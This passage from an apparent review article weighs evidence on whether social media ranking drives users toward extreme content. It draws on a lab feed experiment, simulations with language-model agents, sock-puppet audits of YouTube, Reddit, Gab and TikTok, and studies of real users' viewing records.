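
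Under the second setting, clicks on extreme news from the reader's own side rose by about 20% among both left-leaning and right-leaning readers, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. Centrist readers' clicks didn't change significantly. Centrist items fell from an average position of 2.4 on the shared list to 5.5 on the right-leaning readers' list, while extreme-right items rose from 7.7 to 3.2. The left-leaning readers' list changed less, and moderate-left items ended up above extreme-left ones.

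Each person saw only one list per topic, so repeated exposure can't have shifted their tastes, as it does in the models of growing interest. The feedback loop ran between people, as in Germano and colleagues' model.

The experiment changed both settings at once, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the highlight reward. The claim that personalization matters more rests on the simulations. These predicted the human results well, with a correlation of 0.88 across the eight combinations of topic and setting, but a model could fit those eight points and still divide the effect wrongly between η and λ.

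The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of participants. Clicks within one ranking influence each other, and each topic and setting had only three rankings, too few for a significant result when each ranking counts as one observation. The differences remained significant when D'Ignazi and colleagues grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but even then, extremism didn't rise significantly on climate change, and polarization didn't rise on gender policies.

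In this study, "extreme" covers any outlet that the website Ground News rates as "left" or "right", as well as the far left and far right. Participants often judged the "extreme" articles to be moderate, so the study measured partisan slant. Participants also had to choose a political story from a list with left, centre and right labels, whereas people using a real feed can scroll past politics to other topics. D'Ignazi and colleagues think the effect could be stronger on real platforms, which offer more ways to engage than a single highlight. It could equally be weaker where most of the posts competing for the top position are not political.

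They measured clicks but not beliefs. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes another laboratory feed, and its results suggest that the choice of algorithm can affect beliefs too.

### A platform populated by language models

Larooij and Törnberg's platform had 500 users, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each agent received a persona with details such as age, religion, party and hobbies, based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen agent read a timeline of ten posts and could repost one of them or write a new post about a news headline. Agents could also follow one another.

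After five runs, only about 8% of the ties among Democrats and Republicans crossed party lines. The top 10% of agents had roughly 75–80% of all followers. More partisan agents tended to have more followers and receive more reposts, but the correlations were just 0.11 and 0.09. Partisanship therefore accounted for around 1% of the variation in either measure, and for almost none in one of the five runs.

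Larooij and Törnberg describe a basic platform in which half of every timeline consisted of posts by strangers that had already attracted many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. This contradicts their claim that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms. It also contradicts Törnberg's statement to Ars Technica that "we didn't need to put any algorithms in", as reported in PPC Land's *Social media platform interventions fail to address core structural problems researchers find*. The evidence for amplification without such ranking comes from one of the six changes they tested.

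| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Showed strangers' newest posts instead of their most reposted | The most-followed account fell from 203 followers to 56; party segregation didn't fall; the link between partisanship and influence grew |
| Downplay dominant | Favoured posts with few reposts | The most-followed account fell to 132; segregation and the partisan link stayed about the same |
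| Boost out-partisan | Favoured posts from the other party | Little change |
| Bridging attributes | Favoured posts that a classifier rated as empathetic or well reasoned | Cross-party ties rose from 8% to 13%; the partisan link weakened substantially; attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hide social statistics | Removed follower and repost counts | Little change in the network; somewhat more reposting and following |
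| Hide biographies | Removed profiles when agents decided whom to follow | Little change |

The "bridging attributes" feed ranked posts by their wording rather than by who approved of them, so it differs from bridging-based ranking as defined earlier. An older simulation by Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, included a feed that favoured posts liked by political opponents. That feed produced less toxic conversation across party lines than the two others they tried.

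Surprisingly, replacing engagement ranking with a chronological feed appears to have made matters worse, strengthening the correlation between agents' partisanship and their follower counts. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when no algorithm filters the feed. But the correlation also depends on how much follower counts vary for other reasons. On the basic platform, a lucky early post could win an agent a very large following, and luck has little to do with partisanship. The chronological feed kept the average at 6.9 followers but eliminated these very large followings. If partisanship brought an agent as many extra followers as before, while the overall spread in follower counts halved, the correlation would double. The stronger correlation therefore doesn't establish that agents saw more partisan posts.

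### Reposts as votes

Even the chronological feed selected posts, because agents could still repost. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), which reused the platform's code, explains that an agent gets the chance to follow an author only after reposting them. A repost spreads the post to the reposter's followers, and it can also gain the author a permanent follower who will see later posts.

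Small differences in such votes can have large effects. Suppose everyone has seven followers, no two people share a follower, and each follower has a 10% chance of reposting a moderate's post. The post reaches 7 people, who produce 0.7 reposts on average, which reach another 4.9 people, and so on, for a total of about 23. If the chance is 12% for a partisan's post, the total is about 44. The partisan's post reaches nearly twice as many people, even though each follower is only one-fifth more likely to repost it and no algorithm ranks the posts.

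The simulation is therefore evidence about community voting more than about a platform without any selection. It also works differently from the laboratory feed, where D'Ignazi and colleagues found that people with strong views give more reactions. Larooij and Törnberg's agents took turns at random, about twenty each, and almost every turn produced a post or a repost, so partisans could not be more active than others. They could gain influence only by receiving more reposts. Whether they received more for realistic reasons depends on how closely the agents' tastes resemble those of people.

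### Agents that exaggerate their politics

Michailidis and colleagues tested this by removing sentences from the personas. If a survey respondent rated Donald Trump at 10 or less out of 100, the agent based on that respondent was told that it hates him, and this instruction was present whenever the agent decided what to repost. Other sentences stated the agent's party and 2020 vote.

Agents with complete personas were more partisan than the people they represented, even before they interacted. The gap between their ratings of the two parties was 15 points larger than in the survey. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats in similar terms. On the platform, almost no ties formed across party lines.

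Removing the love-and-hate sentences and the party label produced the largest increase in cross-party ties. Removing the vote as well brought their share close to the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among US state legislators on Twitter. The agents still had their ideology, their demographics and the issues they cared about. Deleting the same sentences only from the public profiles made little difference, so the segregation came mainly from the agents' private instructions rather than from what they could see of one another. These results held across four language models and two kinds of feed.

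The link between partisanship and reposts also weakened. Some of that was inevitable, because Michailidis and colleagues deleted the sentences that conveyed each agent's survey answers but still used those answers to score its partisanship. Still, the effect that Larooij and Törnberg reported was already small, and it depends on a wording choice unrelated to platform design. No version of the personas matched all the real-world figures, so we can't pick the correct one and rerun the experiment.

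Language-model agents can also be too agreeable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that agents built on models with safety and helpfulness training often drift toward consensus in simulated discussions, whereas real platforms are known for conflict. According to research cited in *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), agents do this unless researchers deliberately give them confirmation bias. A simulated platform can therefore look too hostile or too friendly depending on its prompts.

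### Checking simulations against people

Larooij and Törnberg validated their platform by showing that it reproduced familiar patterns: partisan clusters, a small elite with most of the followers, and extra attention for partisans. They repeated the basic run with two other language models and got similar patterns. Reproducing these patterns is a weak test of a mechanism, since many mechanisms can produce clusters and elites. It is a weaker test still of the six changes, because a simulation can resemble today's platforms and still respond to a new feed in ways that people wouldn't.

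In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) added news posts to the feeds of thousands of GPT-4o-mini agents and compared the effect with a field experiment that had added news to people's YouTube recommendations. In the field experiment, each percentage point of extra news in the feed raised news's share of viewing by 1.36 points. Among the agents, it raised news's share of likes, comments, reposts and follows by 1.33 points at the lower dose and 1.11 at the higher one. The similarity is encouraging, although the comparison covers one intervention and sets people's viewing against agents' reactions.

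The same agents responded far too strongly to the order of posts. In a feed of 40 posts, 70% of their reactions went to the first three. If people's attention declined at the rate D'Ignazi and colleagues measured, those three posts would get about 24%. The two tasks differ, but the gap is large. Li and colleagues warn that language models read a feed as one long text instead of scrolling through it, so they advise caution about the size of the effect they found for moving news to the top. The same caution applies to any simulation used to compare ranking rules.

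Simulation results can also depend on details that seem trivial. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or betray the other. Rewriting the same persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with one language model and by about 1 point with another. In their simulated social network, lengthening the feed from five posts to ten made agents with the same opinion interact more with each other, while changing the length of the agents' memory made no significant difference.

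Ye and colleagues argue that simulations need stricter checks as the claims based on them become more ambitious, from suggesting a hypothesis to explaining a mechanism to recommending a policy. By that standard, Larooij and Törnberg's study is a good source of hypotheses. Their broader conclusion, that the problems of social media may lie in its basic architecture rather than its algorithms, needs support from other evidence.

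### Sorting without language models or ranking

Some support comes from a model without language-model agents and therefore without stereotypes. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) simulates 2,000 people, each with one of two fixed opinions, who start out randomly spread over 20 communities. Each person repeatedly meets ten members of their community and moves to another community at random if too few of the ten agree with them.

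Communities can segregate even when people leave only if almost no one they encounter agrees with them. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that none of ten people agrees with you is 1 in 1,024. If people leave only then, about 5% would do so over 50 rounds, and the communities stay mixed. If people also leave when just one of the ten agrees, the chance of leaving in a given round rises to 11 in 1,024, and about 42% would leave at least once. Each departure makes the old community slightly more lopsided and the next departure more likely, until the communities are almost completely segregated.

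In Törnberg's study, personalization had the opposite effect from the one in D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations. When the system matched people with more of those who agreed with them, fewer left and the communities remained more mixed. The two findings are compatible because D'Ignazi and colleagues studied what people click on, while Törnberg studied who stays in a community.

Törnberg also looked for this behaviour on r/MensRights, a large Reddit forum that became more uniform during the early 2010s. Among the users whose language was closest to the forum's average, 13.5% stopped posting for at least six months, compared with 20% of those furthest from it. This is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, because people whose language differs may have other interests. Opinions in the model never change, so it explains segregation but not extremity, and a forum could become uniform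 while remaining moderate.

### Two possible causes, with unequal evidence

The results from the laboratory feed and the simulated platform are compatible. D'Ignazi and colleagues showed that personalization and a highlight reward together can be enough to move human readers toward partisan news, but they didn't test whether the same shift could happen without them. Larooij and Törnberg found on their simulated platform that it could, though their finding rests on a weak correlation among agents with exaggerated politics.

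Both designs let one person's public reaction determine what other people see. In the laboratory, removing personalization and the extra weight on those reactions put centrist news back at the top, even though the system still ranked items by clicks. Larooij and Törnberg never removed reposting, so their chronological feed isn't an equivalent test. That would require a platform where agents can read, post and follow but can't repost. If partisans still gained extra followers there, the cause would have to be the agents' taste in authors. If they didn't, reposting would be the more likely cause, and a platform could address it without changing its ranking formula.

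Ranking algorithms and platform architecture may also interact. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) varies them separately, combining chronological and popularity-based ranking with simplified versions of Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. The effect of the algorithm depended on the architecture. The study measured information quality, not extremity, but the same may well be true of partisan content. If so, a ranking rule that is harmless on one platform could do damage on another.

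## Audits with automated accounts, on one platform and across several

Audits test live platforms instead of simulated ones. Researchers without access to a company's code or logs can still record what it recommends, either by collecting its public lists of recommendations or by running sock puppets, automated accounts that watch, like and scroll according to a script. A sock puppet has no tastes that could change, so if it keeps behaving in the same way while its feed becomes more extreme, the cause must be the ranking or the stock of content. But the researcher decides how the sock puppet behaves, and people may behave differently.

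### Two crawls of YouTube and their opposite conclusions

In 2019 two teams collected YouTube's recommendations without using any viewing history. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) sorted 349 channels into four groups: ordinary media channels; the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ; the "Alt-lite", right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but flirt with their ideas; and the "Alt-right", the only group counted as extreme, whose channels promote white supremacy.

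"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" simulated a visitor who started at a channel, with popular channels more likely as starting points, and followed five recommendations at random. The simulation ran 10,000 times for each starting group. When the visitor followed YouTube's recommendations of whole channels, about 25% of the simulated visits that started in the Intellectual Dark Web reached an Alt-lite channel, and 1.5% reached an Alt-right channel. About 4% of those that started in the Alt-lite reached the Alt-right. When the visitor followed recommendations of individual videos, only about 0.05% of the visits that started in the Alt-lite reached the Alt-right. Even that is probably too high, because the simulation ignored recommendations to channels outside the study, which made up over three-quarters of the video recommendations.

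Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, sorted nearly 800 political channels into groups and estimated how much traffic recommendations sent from one group to another. They concluded that YouTube actively discouraged visits to radical channels and directed people toward mainstream ones.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for a path to extreme channels, while Ledwich and Zaitsev looked at the net direction of traffic. In Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' data, about 3% of the channels recommended on Alt-lite channels were Alt-right, while about 43% of those recommended on Alt-right channels were Alt-lite. But Alt-lite channels had about ten times as many views in 2018 (1.09 billion against 106 million). If each view led to a click on one recommended channel, about 37 million clicks would go from the Alt-lite to the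 Alt-right and about 46 million would go the other way. Recommendations can therefore move more traffic away from the fringe than toward it and still send it many visitors.

Neither crawl could measure the feedback loop, because YouTube had no user behaviour to respond to. McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, argues that Ledwich and Zaitsev's result applies only to people who are new to the platform. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their stronger evidence of radicalization comes from comments. Among people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in 2017 and were still active on the studied channels in 2018, 12% went on to comment on an Alt-right video, compared with under 4% of those who had commented only on media channels. This shows that some people moved toward Alt-right content, but not that recommendations were the cause.

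### YouTube, Reddit and Gab

Whittaker and colleagues added the missing viewing history in January and February 2019. They created three identical YouTube accounts and subscribed each to the same ten far-right and ten apolitical channels. For the first week, the accounts only opened the homepage twice a day, which provided a baseline. After that, the "extreme" account watched ten recommended videos on each visit, seven from far-right channels and three from apolitical ones. The "neutral" account watched three from far-right channels and seven from apolitical ones, and the third account still watched nothing.

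They used the same method on Reddit, with far-right and apolitical forums instead of channels. Gab has a more basic design, so they compared its "Popular" and "Controversial" timelines for each of three topics with "Latest", which mainly shows recent posts.

Two researchers rated every item on a three-level scale developed by Donald Holbrook. "Extreme" items had to legitimize or glorify violence, or present members of a group as less than human. "Fringe" items were radical but didn't justify violence. They might blame an outside group, use insults such as "libtards", or rewrite history. Everything else was "moderate". This scale's "extreme" category is much closer to the strict meaning of extreme content than the measures in most audits. The raters agreed on 81% of a test sample, though they judged long videos by the first five minutes.

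| Platform | Items rated | Fringe | Extreme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,443 | 28% | 6% | After far-right viewing, extreme videos appeared about twice as often and fringe videos 1.39 times as often |
| Reddit | 2,100 | 20% | Under 2% | No significant change after far-right activity |
| Gab | 1,271 | 29% | 7% | "Popular" favoured fringe posts over moderate ones, but not extreme posts |

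YouTube also placed extreme videos higher on the extreme account's homepage, where their median position was 5 out of 18, compared with 10 for moderate videos. The neutral and inactive accounts showed no such difference, and extreme videos became less common on both.

Gab had the highest share of extreme posts, but there was no sign that its ranking favoured them. The amount of extreme material on a platform is therefore weak evidence of whether the ranking amplifies that material.

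The YouTube result is good evidence of personalization, but weaker evidence that YouTube pushes people further than they want to go, because the extreme account subscribed to ten far-right channels and chose their videos 70% of the time. Showing more from those channels would count as amplification compared with the baseline week, but it would also match the interests the account appeared to have. Extreme videos increased more than fringe videos, which suggests that the mix changed as well as the amount, though this rests on only 85 extreme videos across all three accounts and both weeks.

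Comparing the three platforms can't show that ranking by votes is safer than ranking by predicted engagement, even though Reddit relies on votes and Gab's popular timeline may do so too. The platforms also differ in their users, formats, stock of extreme material and rules for removing it. Reddit, for example, can "quarantine" an offensive forum, which takes it out of recommendations. If Reddit's feed contained less extreme content for that reason, changing how it ranks posts would make little difference. A feed that combines many forums can also look moderate while voters inside one forum favour extreme posts.

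The finding of "no significant change" on Reddit is also less informative than it sounds, because Whittaker and colleagues found only 30 extreme posts there, or about five per account per week. If far-right activity had doubled that rate, as it did on YouTube, the increase could still easily have been due to chance. Fringe posts provide a better test because there were 416 of them, and they didn't increase significantly either. On Gab, technical problems limited the researchers to five sessions.

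Each treatment on YouTube and Reddit used only one account. If YouTube had included the extreme account in a trial of some new feature, the effect would have looked like a result of far-right viewing. Twenty-eight visits by the same account don't solve this, because every visit shares whatever is unusual about that account. A proper test of voting would use one platform, one stock of posts and many accounts per condition, and change only the rule that ranks the posts.

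### A hundred thousand sock puppets

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets. The researchers trained each one by having it watch 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political categories ranging from "very left" to "very right". They then recorded the homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation for twenty videos, as YouTube's autoplay would.

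To place a video on the political scale, they looked at who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people sharing a video follow 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, its slant is +0.5. A video at +0.6 or above is labeled "very right". The scale measures how partisan a video's audience is, so a dull speech shared only by party loyalists could score higher than a violent video shared by both sides.

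Homepage recommendations closely matched the sock puppets' training. The first recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left sock puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Videos from the other side made up about 16% of first recommendations for very-left sock puppets and 8% for very-right ones.

Following the recommendations made much less difference. Over the twenty steps, the average slant of very-right videos recommended to very-right accounts rose from +0.77 to +0.79, and that of very-left videos recommended to very-left accounts moved from −0.75 to −0.79. After one step, the share of very-right videos in the very-right accounts' recommendations was 70% higher than at the start, but after twenty steps it was only 37% higher. In a rabbit hole, where each video leads to something more extreme, the increase should start small and grow.

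However, Haroon and colleagues calculated average slant only for videos in the same category as the sock puppet. A centrist account's figure covers only videos with a slant between −0.2 and +0.2, so it couldn't reveal a move from the centre to the far right. The homepage results are more useful here. About 30% of the centrist accounts' first recommendations were centrist and 24% were very right. This noticeable lean to the right was present before the accounts followed any recommendations, so it was not an escalation.

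Haroon and colleagues also used lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled as problematic. The share of recommendations that led to these channels rose from 1.2% after one step to 2.5% after ten. Of the sock puppets, 36% encountered at least one such channel, including about a third of the centrist accounts. These figures are compatible because, if each recommendation has a 2% chance of leading to such a channel, twenty of them give about a 33% chance of seeing at least one.

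This is the audit's best evidence for a drift that builds up, but it could understate or overstate that drift. The lists cover fewer of the channels that appear late in a trail, so the true share may be higher. The lists also combine categories such as "White Identitarian" and "QAnon" with "Socialist", "Religious Conservative" and the Intellectual Dark Web, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues treated as milder than the Alt-right. Channels that few people would call extreme could therefore account for most of a rise in the total.

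### Bots that copy a person and then stop choosing

Haroon and colleagues' accounts always accepted the next video, so their audit measures what YouTube would recommend to a completely passive viewer. It can't show whether real viewers would have chosen something milder or more extreme. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed their study, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, to compare real viewers' choices with what YouTube recommends.

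The researchers selected 125 people from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans and took a sequence of 120 videos for each person. Of these people, 32 watched almost only centrist news and 93 belonged to a group with substantial far-right viewing. That group accounted for only about 1% of viewing histories, so a random sample would have missed most of it.

For each person, four bots logged in and watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then continued along the person's actual path. The others stopped choosing and followed a rule: the top "up next" video, a random video from the sidebar, or a random video from the homepage. The researchers defined the user's preference as

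preference = partisanship of the person's path − partisanship of the rule-following bot's path

Suppose the person's next 60 videos average 0.20, on a scale where 0 is non-partisan, and the "up next" bot's average 0.12. The person's preference is the difference, 0.08, which means they chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have played for them. If YouTube were pulling people toward partisan content against their inclinations, the difference would be negative.

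The gap was positive under all three rules, small for centrists and larger for people who watched more far-right content. In the statistical model for "up next", each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap, so ten added about as much as the starting gap of 0.029. The gap stayed about the same over the 60 videos. Homepage recommendations were more moderate than sidebar recommendations.

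One weakness of the comparison is that the algorithm also influences the person's path. If one of every ten videos in the sidebar is far-right, someone who always clicks on that one will have a much more partisan path than a bot that picks at random. The formula attributes the whole difference to the person, even though every far-right video came from the sidebar. The study therefore shows that following YouTube's recommendations passively is more moderate than choosing for oneself, but not that people would watch as much far-right content if YouTube never recommended any. Viewing records are better evidence on that point, and *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) attributes much of the traffic to extremist channels to subscriptions and external links.

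Selection may also account for part of the gap. Hosseinmardi and colleagues classified people by all 120 videos, including the second 60, which they used for the comparison. People whose far-right viewing increased in the second half were therefore more likely to be in the sample, and YouTube couldn't have predicted that increase from the first half. Even a recommender that matched everyone's tastes on average would then seem to moderate their viewing.

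In a further experiment that doesn't depend on this comparison, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos, and the researchers measured how long far-right recommendations persisted. These recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. On the homepage they lasted longer, especially after a long history. The experiment directly tests how the system responds to what a user watches, which is its half of the feedback loop. The results suggest that the loop is fairly easy to reverse on YouTube, at least for someone who wants to stop watching far-right videos, but the experiment did not measure how many people want to.

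The findings of the two large audits are compatible because they used different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared later recommendations with earlier ones and found small increases in partisan content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with people's own choices and found that the recommendations were milder. A feed can drift slightly toward partisan content and still be more moderate than what its most partisan viewers would choose. The Markup describes a similar result from Brown, Bisbee and colleagues at New York University, who found that YouTube narrowed the ideological range of what people saw but didn't lead most of them to extremist content.

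Whittaker and colleagues may still have been right about early 2019. YouTube began reducing recommendations of "borderline" videos that year, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusion to the period after the change.

### A feed that leans toward one party

TikTok chooses almost everything its users see, so audits of it depend less on assumptions about what users click. The largest political audit is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). Each week from late April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most of the accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels, then scrolled through the "For You" feed for six days. Of 567 attempts, 323 produced usable data, covering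 more than 280,000 recommended videos.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. Most of that opposing content attacked Democrats rather than praising Republicans. According to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's description of the project, anti-Democratic videos appeared 14.2% of the time for Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos appeared 5.8% of the time for Republican accounts.

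Ibrahim and colleagues sorted videos by which party they supported or attacked, without grading how extreme they were, so this result is evidence of a partisan skew but not of growing extremity. Their accounts lasted only a week, so the audit provides little evidence about how a feed changes over months.

The prevalence of attacks is more relevant to the drift toward extreme content. Accounts on both sides received more videos attacking a party than supporting one, as we would expect if hostile posts get more reactions. But attacks are normal in an election campaign, and the audit has no baseline for the share of political videos on TikTok that were attacks.

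Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether popularity could explain the skew. They built 48 models that predicted what the accounts would have seen if recommendations had depended on measures such as likes, comments, shares and follower counts. The observed skew was larger than any of them predicted. This makes raw popularity an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out ranking by engagement. TikTok can use information that outsiders can't see, such as how long similar viewers watched a video, and a system that maximizes predicted watch time could easily produce a skew that public like counts don't explain.

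The supply of videos may also contribute to the skew. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, identifies 75 Republican-aligned channels and 56 Democratic ones. Republican videos came more often from independent creators and Democratic ones from officeholders, both in the training material and among the largest channels in the feed. An independent creator who is good at making short videos may hold viewers longer than a senator's press office can. Ibrahim and colleagues say they can't tell whether the skew comes from deliberate design, the system's response to the available content, or both.

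The direction of the skew also varies between audits. In 2023, the same team concluded that YouTube's political recommendations in the United States leaned left, while Haroon and colleagues found that they leaned right.

### What TikTok does with a controversial interest

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tracked changes over a longer period for 68 accounts with US locations. They ran most of the accounts for 15 days in September 2025. A language model checked whether each video's description and transcript matched the account's assigned topic and stance. If they did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account moved on after a second or two.

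Some accounts first watched 25 videos about cooking and 25 about a controversial topic. Cooking soon dominated their feeds, and controversial videos almost vanished. Watching another 25 controversial videos after three days made hardly any difference.

Another 32 accounts trained only on a controversial topic, although they also watched cooking videos whenever these appeared. Their results depended heavily on the topic:

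| Topic | Videos on the topic, eight accounts combined | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over; the topic disappeared |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few videos at the start; cooking took over later |
| Flat earth | 735 | The topic grew at first; cooking overtook it after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | The topic grew to 60–80% of the feed after a day and stayed there |

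Three of the four topics didn't grow, which suggests that engagement ranking doesn't automatically favour whatever is controversial. The audit's design partly explains this result, because the accounts rewarded every cooking video and cooking videos are plentiful. But political videos faced the same competition and weren't displaced. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains the difference, since hashtags about vaccines are about as widely used as political ones. TikTok may deliberately limit topics associated with misinformation, which would be a choice about the objective, but an outside audit can't confirm this.

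The high share for politics is not unusual for TikTok either. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* found that gaming videos made up 67% of what accounts interested in gaming received, and food videos made up 52% for accounts interested in food. The increase typically began within the first 200 videos. TikTok seems to personalize political and nonpolitical feeds in the same way, and on its own this rapid personalization shows users more of a topic without making the content more extreme.

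Pecher and colleagues also checked whether feeds moved toward one side of an argument. Political accounts mostly received videos that matched their own stance, and the proportion stayed stable. Accounts that favoured flat-earth claims saw far more videos on the subject than accounts that opposed them. Cooking videos eventually crowded out the topic, but most of the flat-earth videos that the favouring accounts did see supported the claims.

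In January 2026, the team ran four more accounts that watched left-wing and right-wing political videos equally. Left-leaning videos made up about 85% of the political videos in their feeds at the start and about 90% at the end. This is the opposite of the Republican skew that Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2024. Pecher and colleagues suggest that news events at the time may have been responsible.

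Other audits of short video are just as mixed. In their review of earlier work, Pecher and colleagues describe one study in which TikTok moved accounts toward far-right content they hadn't sought out, and a large audit of YouTube Shorts about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, in which recommendations quickly moved from politics toward entertainment. The Shorts result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that engagement optimizers lead to extremes, because entertainment is also engaging and there is far more of it.

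### Why audit findings expire

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier audits of how TikTok personalizes its feed. The work took about nine person-months, and several of the original findings no longer held. For example, an audit published in 2022 had found that following a creator was the strongest signal of a user's interests, but in early 2025 the strongest was watching a video.

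Some of the obstacles were in the original research. The published code for one audit lacked essential parts, and the link to another team's code no longer worked. Descriptions left out details such as how long an account should watch each video. In some of the earlier tests, accounts watched the videos they were meant to show interest in for less time than the others, which could have reversed the signal.

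TikTok had changed as well. One of the original audits had used videos about a sports event that was by now long over. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream, and the web page's structure changed several times during the work, which broke the software that read it. TikTok had also become better at detecting bots. It banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and fifteen more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up there. Bans reduce the sample, and they can also bias the results if the accounts that remain are the ones that behave least like the heavy users of interest.

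When Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, the viewing histories were nearly complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows made on the website, unlike those made in the phone app, may not have reached the recommender. Pecher and colleagues' later audit also used the website, so the recommender may have inferred its accounts' interests mainly from what they watched.

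The choice of measure can also determine whether the same data suggest that feeds differ sharply between countries or are mostly shared. Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds by their hashtags. Under a strict measure, based on the fraction of hashtags two videos share, accounts in different countries had about a tenth as much in common as accounts within the United States. Under a lenient measure, which counts two videos as similar if they share any hashtag, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States.

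Even when two accounts did exactly the same things at the same time, their feeds were only 10% similar by the strict measure, compared with 35% in the 2022 audit. With that much variation, a study that assigns one account to each treatment, as Whittaker and colleagues did on other platforms, can't reliably separate the effect of the treatment from chance.

These problems make it impossible to say why TikTok appeared to favour Republicans in 2024 and the left in January 2026. The ranking may have changed, but so had the news, the accounts' training and the way they connected to TikTok. Someone would have to run the same script at both times to find out. Haroon and colleagues do something like this for YouTube, with a tool that publishes each day what the site recommends to left-wing, moderate and right-wing sock puppets. Most other audits are done only once, and an audit done before a change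 in ranking is useful mainly if someone repeats it afterwards.

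## Viewing records of real users

Browsing records show what people choose to watch, which sock puppets can't. Volunteers install software that logs the pages they open, so researchers can see who watches extreme videos and what each person was looking at just before. Most of this research is about YouTube, and it provides much of the evidence for the view that user supply and demand explain extreme content.

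### Cheap video for an existing audience

*Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022) starts with the cost of making a video. Traditional television needs camera operators, editors, writers and producers, whereas one person with a laptop can make an hour of political commentary for YouTube in an hour. Viewers can pay the creator directly, through monthly donations on sites such as Patreon or through "super chats", paid messages that the creator reads out during a live stream. The psychologist Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month on Patreon before leaving the site. A small but devoted audience can therefore support a channel that no broadcaster would carry.

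Munger and Phillips argue that this audience may have existed before the videos did. Unemployment, isolation and a sense of powerlessness make far-right ideas more attractive, and some of the people affected have a lot of free time. They previously had little to watch that matched their views, and mainstream outlets neglected some of the subjects that interested them. At their peak in 2016, 35 right-wing channels had 10 of the 100 most-viewed videos in a month's search results for "feminism", while 219 mainstream media channels, which uploaded at least twenty times as many videos, had 5.

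Viewing trends fit this account. Munger and Phillips divided the 35 channels into Conservative, Alt-Lite and Alt-Right groups. Views of the Alt-Lite and Alt-Right channels fell steeply from mid-2017, even though both groups were uploading more videos, while views of the Conservative channels kept growing or levelled off. The decline began well before January 2019, when YouTube announced that it would demote such content. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers had watched the far right because nothing closer to their own views was available, and that they left once more mainstream conservatives joined YouTube.

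Viewing of extreme videos declined even as uploads grew, which suggests that a large supply and a recommender aren't enough to create an audience. But public view counts don't show how viewers arrived, so the decline could reflect either lost interest or fewer recommendations. Munger and Phillips accept that their data don't rule out a large role for recommendations, and that YouTube may have changed its system before 2019 in ways that hurt the far right.

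### Who watched, and how they got there

For *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tracked the web browsing of a large representative panel between 2016 and 2019. A small group of people did most of the far-right viewing. Of the views of alternative and extreme videos, 36–41% came from links outside YouTube, 36–39% came from another video, and 21–23% came from elsewhere on YouTube. The researchers concluded that this viewing reflected people's preferences both on and off the platform, but they couldn't see which videos YouTube had recommended or which channels people subscribed to.

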